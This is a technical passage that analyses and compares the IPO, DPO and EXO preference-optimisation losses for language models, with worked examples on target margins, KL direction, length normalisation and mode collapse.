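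Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues printed the same two pairs in both versions of the paper, so the error is probably in the description. Adding one pair in which y_c loses to y_a reproduces the pattern they report. DPO's optimum then excludes y_c at any β, while IPO's optimum gives it a probability of 0.32 at τ = 10, 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. DPO's loss function implies that it excludes any response that has lost every comparison, so this conclusion does not depend on the experiment.

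The last experiment, which has four actions with known preference probabilities, is harder to reconstruct. It appears in the AISTATS version but not the November 2023 one. Each row below starts with one action's probabilities of beating each of the four. The remaining columns are recomputed for a uniform μ.

| Action | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average win rate | Fitted Bradley-Terry reward | Average log-odds |
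|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −0.54 | −1.15 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.28 | −0.27 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4, which beats every other action, whereas DPO picks y1 because it beats y2 with probability 0.99. They are right about IPO, whose optimal policy gives y4 a probability of 0.78 and y1 a probability of 0.12. But y4 also has the highest Bradley-Terry reward, so DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 gives it a probability above 0.999. Even the average log-odds, which the logit version of ΨPO maximises, put y4 ahead of y1.

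The reference policy in this experiment is uniform. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues do not give the sampling distribution and did not release their code. However, no sampling distribution could explain the result if the two actions in each pair were independent draws from it. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every action,

E_μ[σ(r(y) − r(y'))] = p(y).

The left side rises with r(y), so an action with a higher average win rate must have a higher fitted reward. DPO and IPO then favour the same action whatever μ is. The reported split could arise if the data contained far more comparisons of y1 with y2 than of any other pair. A similar calculation puts the required ratio at about 22 to 1.

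The equation applies beyond this example, whenever the pairs are independent draws from one distribution, DPO has a finite optimum and the policy can take any form. Under these conditions, DPO and IPO rank responses in the same order by their probability relative to the reference policy, but they change those probabilities by different amounts.

### When the minimum is unique

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that π* is the only minimum of the IPO loss if μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses. The proof writes the loss as a function of the policy's logits (its unnormalised log-probabilities), which gives a sum of squared differences between logits, plus linear and constant terms. This function curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to all the logits, and moving in that direction leaves the policy unchanged.

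An appendix gives a counterexample in which the condition fails. The reference policy is uniform over three responses, but μ produces only y1 and y2. The loss then fixes the ratio of π(y1) to π(y2) and leaves π(y3) free. Suppose y1 always beats y2 and τ = 0.1, so that the ratio must be e^5, or about 148. The loss is minimised by a policy that gives y1 a probability of 0.993 and never produces y3, but also by one that produces y3 99% of the time and splits the rest between y1 and y2 in that ratio.

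For language models, IPO's loss has no unique optimal policy, because the reference model gives some probability to every possible string and a data set contains only a few of them. A unique optimum requires a chain of comparisons linking every response to every other, but most prompts come with a single pair. Fisch and colleagues found that DPO's optimal policies can put nearly all their probability on responses that are not in the data. IPO's can too. Training normally avoids this because it starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient, so the outcome depends on the network and the optimiser as well as on the loss.

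IPO fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so the preferred response can become less likely, as it can under DPO. The loss on "blue" and "green" can be zero whether the probability of "blue" is 0.55 or 0.05, as long as the probability of "green" changes in proportion.

*3D-Properties* (2024) gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two response probabilities. Each derivative is inversely proportional to its probability. At h = 2 and τ = 0.1, its magnitude is about 11 for "blue" and about 600 for "green". The loss is therefore much more sensitive to a small absolute change in the rejected response's probability, and this sensitivity grows as that probability falls. DPO has the same imbalance because its loss depends on the same h.

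### Independent draws from one distribution

Proposition 3 assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, which it needs for the mixed products, and that they come from the same distribution, which makes the average of p equal to ½. Real preference data often break both assumptions. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe several widely used data sets in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. UltraFeedback has responses from four different language models for each prompt. Stanford Human Preferences pairs Reddit comments and treats one as preferred if it was posted later but received more upvotes, so whether a pair enters the data set depends on which comment won.

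IPO can still fit such data, because the loss only needs labelled pairs, but the resulting policy no longer maximises the average win rate against any single μ. For example, removing the third pair from the first bandit data set leaves y_a beating y_b and y_b beating y_c, with no comparison between y_a and y_c. Both remaining margins can then reach 1/(2τ), which puts y_a ahead of y_c by 1/τ instead of 2/(3τ). The policy therefore moves further from the reference, even though the removed comparison agreed with the other two.

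A chain of four such comparisons gives the first response a margin of 2/τ over the last, whereas no margin could exceed 1/τ with independent sampling. The target limits the margin only between responses that were compared directly, so the margins along a chain can add up.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

The margin measures change relative to the reference policy, so a policy can reach its target and still prefer the worse response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove this in an appendix. If

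log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] < −1/(2τ),

then a policy with zero IPO loss on the pair still gives y_l the higher probability. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely as the preferred one. At τ = 0.1, IPO reduces that factor to e^3, about 20, and stops.

Misranked pairs are common. On a test set of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each gave the preferred response the higher probability only about 46% of the time. This is partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, the figures rose to between 50% and 53%.

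DPO has no target margin, so in principle it can correct any ranking. It corrects a misranked pair once its loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the wrong response. At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.37 for c = 8 but 0.007 for c = 50. Few pairs reach it in practice. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small model, on the Anthropic data, fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs had been corrected by the time validation loss was lowest.

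It isn't clear that IPO should correct these rankings. The objective is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, and a good long answer may reasonably be less probable than a mediocre short one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. For developers who want the order corrected, they suggest a larger target margin, or a separate one for each pair that takes the reference model's log-ratio into account. A larger target for all pairs requires a smaller τ, which lets the policy move further from the reference model even on pairs that were never misranked.

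### Sums, averages and the meaning of τ in code

The derivation assigns each response a single probability. In a language model, log π(y) is a sum over tokens, so u(y) tends to grow with length. A shift of 0.025 in each token's log-probability adds up to 5 over 200 tokens but only 0.5 over 20. DPO's loss flattens as the margin h grows, whereas IPO's squared error penalises a margin above the target as heavily as one equally far below it. Length can therefore increase IPO's loss by pushing the margin in either direction.

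Hugging Face first added IPO to TRL, its open-source training library, without mentioning length in the documentation. It then corrected the implementation. Argilla, a data-labelling company, told readers of its blog series *RLHF and alternatives* to install the development version of TRL because of a discrepancy in IPO. Hugging Face's later documentation stated that the IPO loss averages log-likelihoods over the tokens of a response, while DPO sums them, and cited the IPO paper for this. Both versions of the paper define h by the probabilities of whole responses, and neither mentions averaging or length.

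Averaging changes what τ means. If both responses have n tokens, the averaged margin is h/n, and the loss becomes

(h/n − 1/(2τ))² = (1/n²)(h − n/(2τ))².

Averaging the log-probabilities over a response's n tokens gives the summed loss with τ/n in place of τ, apart from a constant factor. For responses of 200 tokens and τ = 0.1, the target margin on the whole response is 1,000 instead of 5. Getting a target of 5 with averaging would require τ = 20. At the usual small values of τ, training will probably end long before the policy reaches the target. Early stopping then limits the margin, as it does in DPO.

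When lengths differ, the optimal policy changes form too. The symmetry argument still works with u(y)/|y| in place of u(y), where |y| is the number of tokens, because the averaged margin is still a difference between two terms that each depend on one response. The minimum is at

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(|y| [p(y)/τ − k]),

with the constant k chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with an average win rate above kτ become more likely and the rest less likely, and in both cases the shift grows with length. This is not the policy that maximises the IPO objective, in which length plays no part.

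There are still reasons to average log-likelihoods. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) argue that direct alignment losses depend on a response's log-likelihood, which changes with the response's length. Gheshlaghi Azar, first author on the IPO paper, is a co-author. Length normalisation has since spread to other losses. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes several length-normalised alignment losses, including a version of DPO.

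Researchers have not settled on whether IPO should sum or average log-ratios. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) defines the IPO loss with summed log-ratios and no normalisation. In August 2026, Hugging Face's documentation entry for IPO no longer mentioned averaging, so users had to check the code to see which version they were running. The same documentation lists a separate length-normalised option for DPO.

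TRL also uses one setting, beta, for both DPO and IPO, with a default of 0.1. For IPO, Hugging Face says beta is the paper's τ. The older documentation described it as the reciprocal of the gap between the two log-ratios, which is off by a factor of two because the gap at the minimum is 1/(2τ). Someone who switches from DPO to IPO and leaves beta at 0.1 therefore gets a target margin of 5 if the code sums the log-probabilities, or 5 per token if it averages them.

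## EXO's objective: matching the optimal policy by reverse KL

IPO replaces the reward in RLHF's objective with a win rate. EXO keeps the reward and the objective, and changes the way the policy approaches the optimum. Its starting point is an identity that the derivation of DPO passes through without using it fully. Dividing J by −β turned the objective into KL(π‖π*) − log Z, so

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

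Since Z doesn't depend on π, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the optimal policy. DPO's derivation uses only the case where the divergence is zero, but the identity holds for every policy. For example, if two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability and β = 1, then the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.73 and has J = 0.62. The reference policy has J = 0.5, and its reverse KL of 0.12 equals the difference in J.

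If a network cannot express π*, its best policy under the RLHF objective is the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) noted the identity before Ji and colleagues did. It treats π_ref as a prior belief about good responses and π* as the belief after taking the reward into account. Ji and colleagues say that earlier researchers used the identity only for analysis and that EXO is the first practical loss built on it.

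### Splitting β between the policy and the reward

EXO has two positive coefficients, β_π and β_r, whose product is β. The second divides the reward, as β did. The first defines a tempered version of the policy,

π̃(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^(β_π).

Tempering multiplies every log-ratio by β_π, so for β_π below 1 the tempered policy lies between the reference policy and the trained one. For example, if π_ref assigns equal probability to two responses and π assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, then at β_π = 0.5 the odds fall from 9 to 3, and the tempered probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

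The generalised objective scores the tempered policy:

E_π̃[r(y)] − β_r KL(π̃‖π_ref).

This has the same form as J, so the best π̃ is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β_r). Undoing the tempering divides the exponent by β_π and gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/(β_π β_r)), which is π*. For a policy of unlimited capacity, every split of the same β therefore has the same optimum (Theorem 3.1 of the EXO paper).

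DPO is at one end of the range, with β_π = β and β_r = 1, because it multiplies the log-ratios by β and leaves the reward unscaled. PPO is at the other end, with β_π = 1 and β_r = β.

The split does matter for a policy that cannot reach π*, because the objective then scores π̃, while users get π. The two policies are the same, and the objective is identical to J, only when β_π = 1. Ji and colleagues recommend β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 0.1, so in practice "exact" in EXO's name refers to the generalised objective.

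### The loss on K responses

The reverse KL is an average over responses from a policy that changes at every training step. Reinforcement learning deals with this by sampling afresh as it goes. EXO samples from π_ref instead and corrects for the difference by giving each response the weight π̃(y)/π_ref(y). This is importance sampling, and it leaves two constants that nobody can compute, one that normalises π̃ and one that normalises its target. EXO avoids both by normalising over a small sample:

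1. Draw K responses y_1, …, y_K to the same prompt from π_ref, and score each with a reward model.
2. Normalise the policy's log-ratios u_i = log[π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)] over the sample: p(i) = exp(β_π u_i) / Σ_j exp(β_π u_j).
3. Normalise the rewards in the same way: q(i) = exp(r_i/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r).
4. Take the reverse KL between the two lists: L_EXO = KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)].

Training minimises the average of this loss over prompts and samples. When developers have only preference pairs, K is 2 and a smoothed label replaces q.

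For an example with K = 3, suppose there is a third answer, "grey", in addition to "blue" and "green". Its log-probability has risen from −2.0 to −1.2, and a reward model scores the three answers 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 0.1, the lists are as follows.

| Response | u | Reward | p | q | log(p/q) | Push on log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.386 | 0.665 | −0.544 | +0.137 |
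| grey | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.472 | 0.245 | +0.656 | −0.116 |
| green | −1.6 | 0.0 | 0.142 | 0.090 | +0.456 | −0.021 |

The loss is 0.386 × (−0.544) + 0.472 × 0.656 + 0.142 × 0.456 = 0.164. It reaches zero when p and q agree, which requires each margin to equal the difference in reward divided by β. Here β is 0.05, so the target margins are 2 for "blue" over "grey" and 4 for "blue" over "green". The current margins are −0.4 and 2.0. Fisch and colleagues' reward model distillation has the same targets but uses squared error instead of the KL divergence. If the reward model gives finite rewards, neither method has infinite target margins, as DPO does when labels are unanimous.

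### What each response contributes to the gradient

The last column of the table comes from the gradient,

∇L_EXO = −β_π Σ_k p(k) [KL(p‖q) − log(p(k)/q(k))] ∇log π(y_k).

Ji and colleagues print it without the factor β_π, which is correct only when β_π = 1. The first term in the brackets, which they call the "distributional gap", equals the loss and is the same for every response in the sample. The second, a "point-wise correction", is positive for a response that the policy overweights relative to the reward model and negative for one that it underweights.

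A descent step raises a response's log-probability if log(p/q) is below the gap and lowers it otherwise. In the example the gap is 0.164, so the step would still raise the log-probability of a response that the policy overweighted by 10%. The pushes always sum to zero.

Each push also contains the factor p(k), so a response that the policy has made very unlikely has little influence on the gradient. The forward KL, KL(q‖p), lacks this factor, and its push on log π(y_k) is β_π[q(k) − p(k)]. For the three answers above, that gives +0.140, −0.113 and −0.026, almost the same as EXO. But if p were 0.01 for "blue" and 0.495 for each of the others, the forward KL would push "blue" up by 0.33 and EXO by only 0.027.

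### The link to reinforcement learning

Theorem 3.2 justifies the construction by showing that, as K goes to infinity, the gradient of the EXO loss becomes the gradient of KL(π̃‖π̃*), where π̃*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β_r) is the target of the tempered policy. By the identity above, this is also the gradient of the generalised objective divided by −β_r. The theorem holds at any parameter values, so in this limit EXO and reinforcement learning have the same direction of improvement throughout training, as well as the same optimum.

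The proof uses the law of large numbers. For responses drawn from π_ref, the average of π̃(y)/π_ref(y) approaches 1, because π̃ sums to 1 over all responses. The average of exp(r(y)/β_r) approaches the constant that normalises π̃*. When these limits replace the two averages, the loss on the sample becomes an importance-sampled estimate of the full divergence.

### The charge against DPO

Ji and colleagues then apply the same construction to DPO. They generalise its loss from two responses to K, with the reward distribution q as a soft label:

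−Σ_i q(i) log p(i).

The generalised DPO loss differs from the forward KL, KL(q‖p), only by a term that the policy cannot affect. As K goes to infinity, the gradient of this loss becomes that of KL(π̃*‖π̃) (Theorem 3.3). EXO and the generalised DPO therefore use the KL divergence between the same two distributions, but in opposite directions.

Papers differ in which direction of the KL divergence they call forward and which they call reverse. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present *f-PO*, a general family of losses that includes both EXO and DPO. They call EXO the forward KL and DPO the reverse, based on the order of terms in their general formula, where the trained policy comes first. This naming doesn't change the losses. They acknowledge in a footnote that their reading differs from that of other papers, but their related work section still describes EXO as minimising the reverse KL.

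Ji and colleagues conclude that the direction of the KL divergence affects how the trained policy behaves. An optimal policy may have several modes, meaning separate groups of responses with high probability. The forward KL requires the trained policy to cover all of them, and they argue that a policy with limited capacity will then also put probability on poor responses between the modes. They call this mean-seeking. The reverse KL is mode-seeking, because it lets the policy settle on one mode. They prefer this for a deployed model because its answers are at least good.

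Theorem 3.3 does not quite cover DPO as people use it, mainly because DPO has K = 2, while the theorem needs K to go to infinity. DPO also has β_π = β, so even in the limit the theorem would describe DPO's tempered policy. A smaller difference is that DPO uses preference labels instead of rewards. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average label on a pair is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), which is q at β_r = 1, so replacing rewards with many labels changes nothing on average.

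The whole charge also depends on the policy being unable to represent π*, since otherwise the two divergences share a minimum.

### A restricted policy fitted both ways

Suppose a model writes two words that each have a British and an American spelling. Readers accept either style but dislike a mixture, and the optimal policy mixes them only 2% of the time. The model must choose each word's spelling independently, using the British one with probability p. Both spellings are then British with probability p², both are American with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise they are mixed.

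| Policy | Both British | Both American | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL fit, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL fit, p = 0.976 | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The forward fit matches the overall share of British spellings but mixes British and American spellings half the time. The reverse fit almost never uses American spelling and rarely mixes the two. A policy with p = 0.024 does equally well, and the starting point determines which of the two solutions the fit reaches. The reverse KL is 1.27 for the forward fit and 0.67 for the reverse fit, so the reverse fit is better by 0.6β under RLHF's objective.

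The example supports Ji and colleagues' account of how the two divergences affect a restricted policy. It also shows a drawback of reverse KL, which is the loss of a whole class of acceptable answers. Ji and colleagues also warn that because EXO and PPO concentrate on the modes of the reward model, it matters more that those modes are the right ones.

### The cost of a small sample

EXO may not find the second fit when K is small. Suppose the reference policy in the example is p = 0.5 and β_π = 1. For K = 2 and K = 4, the EXO loss is smallest at p = 0.5, the same policy that minimises the forward KL. The policy p = 0.5 stops being a minimum only when K reaches 5.

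The reason is the normalisation. The reverse KL over all responses gives little weight to those the policy seldom produces, so a policy can stop using American spelling with little penalty. EXO normalises within each sample, so every sample has the same total weight however unlikely its responses have become. A sample containing an American answer and a mixed one still counts in full and pulls p back towards the middle.

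Tempering can also remove the effect. With the same β but β_π = 0.5, the target for the tempered policy mixes spellings 12.5% of the time instead of 2%, so the loss penalises compromise less. The loss is then smallest at p = 0.5 even as K goes to infinity. Ji and colleagues used K = 4 and β_π = 0.5 on most of their tasks when training from a reward model. The numbers in this example are invented, and other targets would give other thresholds, but minimising a reverse KL over small samples is clearly not enough to make a restricted policy mode-seeking.

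A policy that can represent π* does not have this problem. If p equals q in every sample, every margin is correct and the policy equals π*, even for K = 2.

The sample also becomes less informative as training proceeds, because it always comes from the starting model. If KL(π‖π_ref) reaches 10, a typical response from the trained policy is about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely under π as under π_ref, so it would take roughly 22,000 draws from the reference to get a response of that kind. With K at 4 or 8, nearly all of the comparisons then involve responses that the policy no longer gives. The weights also become lopsided. At β_π = 1, a response whose log-ratio is 10 above the others has 22,000 times their weight, and the rest of the sample barely counts. At β_π = 0.5 the factor is 148, which is an argument for tempering. PPO avoids both problems by sampling from the current policy, but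 it has to generate text throughout training.

### Can a language model represent the optimal policy?

Ji and colleagues argue that a language model cannot match π* exactly, because it produces text one token at a time while π* depends on a reward for the finished response. They cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that such models cannot capture every distribution defined by a score on whole sequences.

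The premise that π* is out of reach is reasonable, because its next-token probabilities are too hard to compute exactly. Any distribution over strings can be broken down into such probabilities. For π*, the probability of the next token is proportional to its probability under π_ref times the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might write afterwards. If the reward depends on whether a long proof is valid, even the first token's probability depends on the validity of the proofs that could follow it. No network of practical size will get all such probabilities right.

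Unlike the policy with independent spellings, a real language model can look at the first word before choosing the second, so it can represent both consistent styles at once. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show how much this flexibility matters in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They fitted a target with two peaks using each divergence in turn. When the fitted distribution was a single bell curve, the reverse KL chose one peak and the forward KL spread across both, as the textbooks describe. When it had a separate probability for each outcome, both divergences recovered both peaks.

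GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a lack of variety usually has another source, the optimal policy itself. For any two responses,

log[π*(y)/π*(y')] = log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] + [r(y) − r(y')]/β.

At β = 0.001, a value described as common in reinforcement learning, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely at the start. With EXO's recommended product of β = 0.05, the same advantage makes it about 7 times as likely, but an advantage of 1 makes it about 485 million times as likely. A target distribution this concentrated has one mode, so a policy trained to match it by either forward or reverse KL will lose its variety.

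When two answers have equal rewards, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem do, the ratio of their probabilities stays where the reference model had it for any β, so the objective never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at some value of β. In one of their simulations, the rewards were 0.75 and 1.0, and the answer with the lower reward was about 6.7 times as likely as the other under the reference policy. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.13, and the trained policy switched its preference between 0.15 and 0.10.

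They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. All but one of the runs with ordinary KL-regularised training ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it already favoured before this training. The shape of π* cannot fully explain this, because with equal rewards the optimal policy would have kept the original odds, so something in the training must have moved the policy away from its target. Their remedy changes the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold has the same probability in the target, and it preserved variety in this task.

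*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the problem to the objective. It argues that maximising average reward itself causes the collapse and that the KL penalty only counteracts it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability under the policy.

This doesn't contradict EXO's theorems, but it weakens the argument that DPO's main fault is spreading over modes, since at small β there may be only one mode. The direction of the penalty is a separate matter. Replacing KL(π‖π_ref) in the objective with KL(π_ref‖π) would change the optimal policy itself, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training would then not amount to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target.

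### DPO as a misspecified estimator

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* starts from the same premise as the EXO paper, a policy too limited to reach π*, and finds a different fault. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y') KL(P(y ≻ y') ‖ σ(βh(y, y'))),

where the sum runs over pairs and n(y, y') is the number of times each pair appears in the data. The truth comes first, as in a forward KL, although the paper calls it a reverse KL. But each divergence is between two probabilities of winning a comparison, not between two distributions over responses. If the policy can match all the preferences, the counts do not matter. If it cannot, they decide which preferences it sacrifices.

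The paper's example has three responses, a, b and c, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make a more likely only by making b less likely. Training starts from θ = 0, and nearly all the data compare a with c. Training raises θ, which correctly makes a more likely than c but also makes b, the best response, less likely. The table gives the results at β = 1 when every comparison is between a and c, and the policies that minimise the two divergences from π*.

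| Policy | a (reward 2) | b (reward 3) | c (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DPO on comparisons of a and c | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Forward KL from π* | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Reverse KL to π* | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

DPO lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it, because RLHF's optimum is the reverse KL fit in the last row. More data would not help DPO, and neither would a reference policy with better coverage, since the reference is already uniform. Equal numbers of the three comparisons would help, because θ would then move in the right direction.

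To repair DPO without changing the data, the paper adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty restricts them to values that do not change RLHF's solution, at least for policies close to the reference.

The forward KL also raises b in this example, and the reverse KL raises it only somewhat more. DPO goes wrong here because of the choice of pairs, and reversing the divergence would not correct that. If EXO had only the comparison of a with c and the true difference in their rewards, its loss would be zero at θ = 1, the same value at which DPO stops.

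## EXO on preference pairs, beside DPO and IPO

Most developers have labelled pairs but no reward model, so they cannot compute the reward distribution in EXO's loss. For them, Ji and colleagues reduce the loss to its smallest case, K = 2, where the two responses are y_w and y_l. The preference label, smoothed from (1, 0) to (1 − ε, ε), replaces the reward distribution.

Write z = β_π h for the margin multiplied by the policy's coefficient. Normalising the log-ratios over two responses gives y_w a probability of σ(z) and y_l a probability of σ(−z). DPO uses the same two probabilities, with β in place of β_π. The reverse KL between them and the label is

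L_EXO = σ(z) log[σ(z)/(1 − ε)] + σ(−z) log[σ(−z)/ε].

When z rises slightly, σ(z) rises at the rate σ(z)σ(−z) and σ(−z) falls at the same rate. The changes inside the two logarithms cancel, because the probabilities always sum to 1. What remains is that rate times the difference between the logarithms. Since log[σ(z)/σ(−z)] is simply z,

dL_EXO/dz = σ(z)σ(−z)(z − z*), where z* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The slope is negative below z* and positive above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at z = z*. Ji and colleagues set ε to 0.001 throughout and β_π to 0.5 on most tasks. That makes z* = log 999 = 6.9 and the target margin z*/β_π = 13.8. On one task, writing film reviews with positive sentiment, they used β_π = 0.1, which raises the target to 69.

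For "blue" and "green", h = 2, so setting β_π = 0.5 gives z = 1 and a loss of 1.28. A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of "blue" and lowers that of "green" with weight β_π σ(z)σ(−z)(z* − z) = 0.58. DPO's weight on the same pair at β = 0.5 was 0.134.

At ε = 0 the EXO loss is infinite for every finite margin, because the label is in the denominator inside the logarithm. DPO's loss stays finite because its label multiplies the logarithm, so a label of zero removes a term.

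The consequences that follow are calculations from this loss, not results that Ji and colleagues report.

### The label as a reward

Expanding the logarithms gives another form of the loss:

L_EXO = z* σ(−z) − H + constant,

where H is the entropy of the pair (σ(z), σ(−z)), which is largest when the two are equal. Minimising this is a tiny version of RLHF. The policy chooses between two responses, earns z* for the preferred one and nothing for the other, and pays a penalty for straying from an even choice.

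The version with a reward model uses the rewards divided by β_r for this purpose. At β_r = 0.1, a z* of 6.9 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69. The pair loss assigns that difference to every pair, whether people found y_w slightly better or far better. IPO also has a fixed target for each label.

Lowering ε raises the target slowly. At β_π = 0.5, the target is 4.4 for ε = 0.1, 9.2 for ε = 0.01, 13.8 for ε = 0.001 and 27.6 for ε = 0.000001. At the same β_π, ε = 0.076 gives EXO a target of 5, which matches IPO at τ = 0.1. As ε approaches zero, the first term dominates, and after division by z* the loss becomes σ(−z). This loss always falls as the margin grows, so EXO, like DPO, would have no target margin.

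### Target margins when people disagree

Suppose that a share q of the labels on a pair favour y_w. A label for y_w contributes z − z* to the slope and a label for y_l contributes z + z*, so the slope of the average loss is

σ(z)σ(−z)[z − (2q − 1)z*].

The minimum is at z = (2q − 1)z*. Like IPO's minimum, it is linear in q, because the policy's average reward is linear in the labels. DPO's minimum is at z = logit(q).

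Smoothed DPO lies between the two. Its minimum is at the logit of q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, which equals z* when the labels are unanimous, as for EXO. Label smoothing therefore gives DPO the same finite target as EXO without reversing the KL divergence.

The table uses β = β_π = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001.

| Share q preferring y_w | DPO | Smoothed DPO | IPO | EXO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
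| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 | infinite | 13.8 | 5.0 | 13.8 |

With these settings, EXO's target margin is finite, but it is larger than DPO's for every q between 0.5 and about 0.999. When four people in five prefer y_w, DPO's optimum gives σ(z) = 0.8, which matches the split. EXO's gives 0.984, or odds of 63 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. EXO's margin is smaller than plain DPO's only when labels are almost unanimous.

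On a single pair, EXO at these settings has the same optimum as IPO at τ = β_π/(2z*) = 0.036, for any q. IPO stays much closer to the reference policy in the table because it uses τ = 0.1, which is nearly three times as large. Much of the gap between EXO and DPO also comes from the settings. EXO would match DPO on nearly even preferences if β_π were 3.45 times β.

However, no choice of coefficient makes the two agree for every q. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, reward differences of 1 and 4 give preference probabilities of 0.73 and 0.98. RLHF's optimal margins are then in the ratio 1 to 4, which DPO reproduces. EXO on individual labels has its optima at z = 3.2 and z = 6.7, a ratio of about 1 to 2. So even with unlimited labels and a policy that can take any form, EXO's pair loss does not lead to RLHF's optimal policy.

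A developer with several labels per pair can avoid the distortion by using the share of labels each response received, (q, 1 − q), as the label distribution. The reverse KL is then smallest at z = logit(q), as DPO's loss is. Unanimous pairs would still need smoothing, and the method doesn't help when each pair has only one label.

### How strongly each loss corrects a pair

Two losses with the same minimum can lead to different policies if training stops early or if pairs compete for the same parameters. The slopes then matter as much as the targets. The slope with respect to z is −σ(−z) for DPO and −σ(−z) + ε for smoothed DPO. A negative slope means that training widens the margin. The table uses the same settings as before, and its IPO column uses the loss in the form (τh − ½)².

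| z | Margin h | DPO | Smoothed DPO | IPO | EXO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.6 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.2 | −1.73 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.0067 | −0.0057 | +0.2 | −0.013 |
| 10 | 20 | −0.00005 | +0.00095 | +0.6 | +0.00014 |

IPO's numbers scale with the constant that multiplies its loss, so only their pattern down the column is informative. IPO pulls harder the further a pair is from its target, in either direction. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that have moved the wrong way. EXO pushes hardest near z = 0, where every pair starts, and more weakly on either side.

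At z = −5, EXO's slope is only about a twelfth of DPO's, because the factor σ(z) shrinks it, as p(k) does in the loss on K responses. The extra training time EXO needs grows quickly as the starting z falls. If z moves at a rate proportional to the slope, moving a pair from −5 to 0 takes DPO 6 units of training time and EXO 15. Starting from −10, DPO needs 11 units and EXO about 1,400.

Every pair starts at z = 0, however the reference model ranks it, so training has moved a pair with z = −5 the wrong way. This usually happens because other examples outweigh the pair's label. Whether or not the label is correct, EXO's gradient on the pair is then nearly zero, while DPO's stays near its maximum. The small gradient is useful if the label is a mistake, but if the label is correct and the pair is an exception to a common pattern, EXO may never learn the exception.

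EXO's loss has a steeper slope than DPO's in the middle of the range, from about z = −2.1 to z = 5.9. Moving z from 0 to 5 takes 58 units of training with EXO and 152 with DPO.

Near the target, EXO's loss pulls the margin only weakly towards it. At z = 5 the slope is already below 1% of its starting value, so a short run will probably end before the margin reaches the target. If the margin does overshoot, the loss can rise by at most −log(1 − ε), which is 0.001. IPO also has a finite target margin, but its squared loss grows without limit as the margin rises above it.

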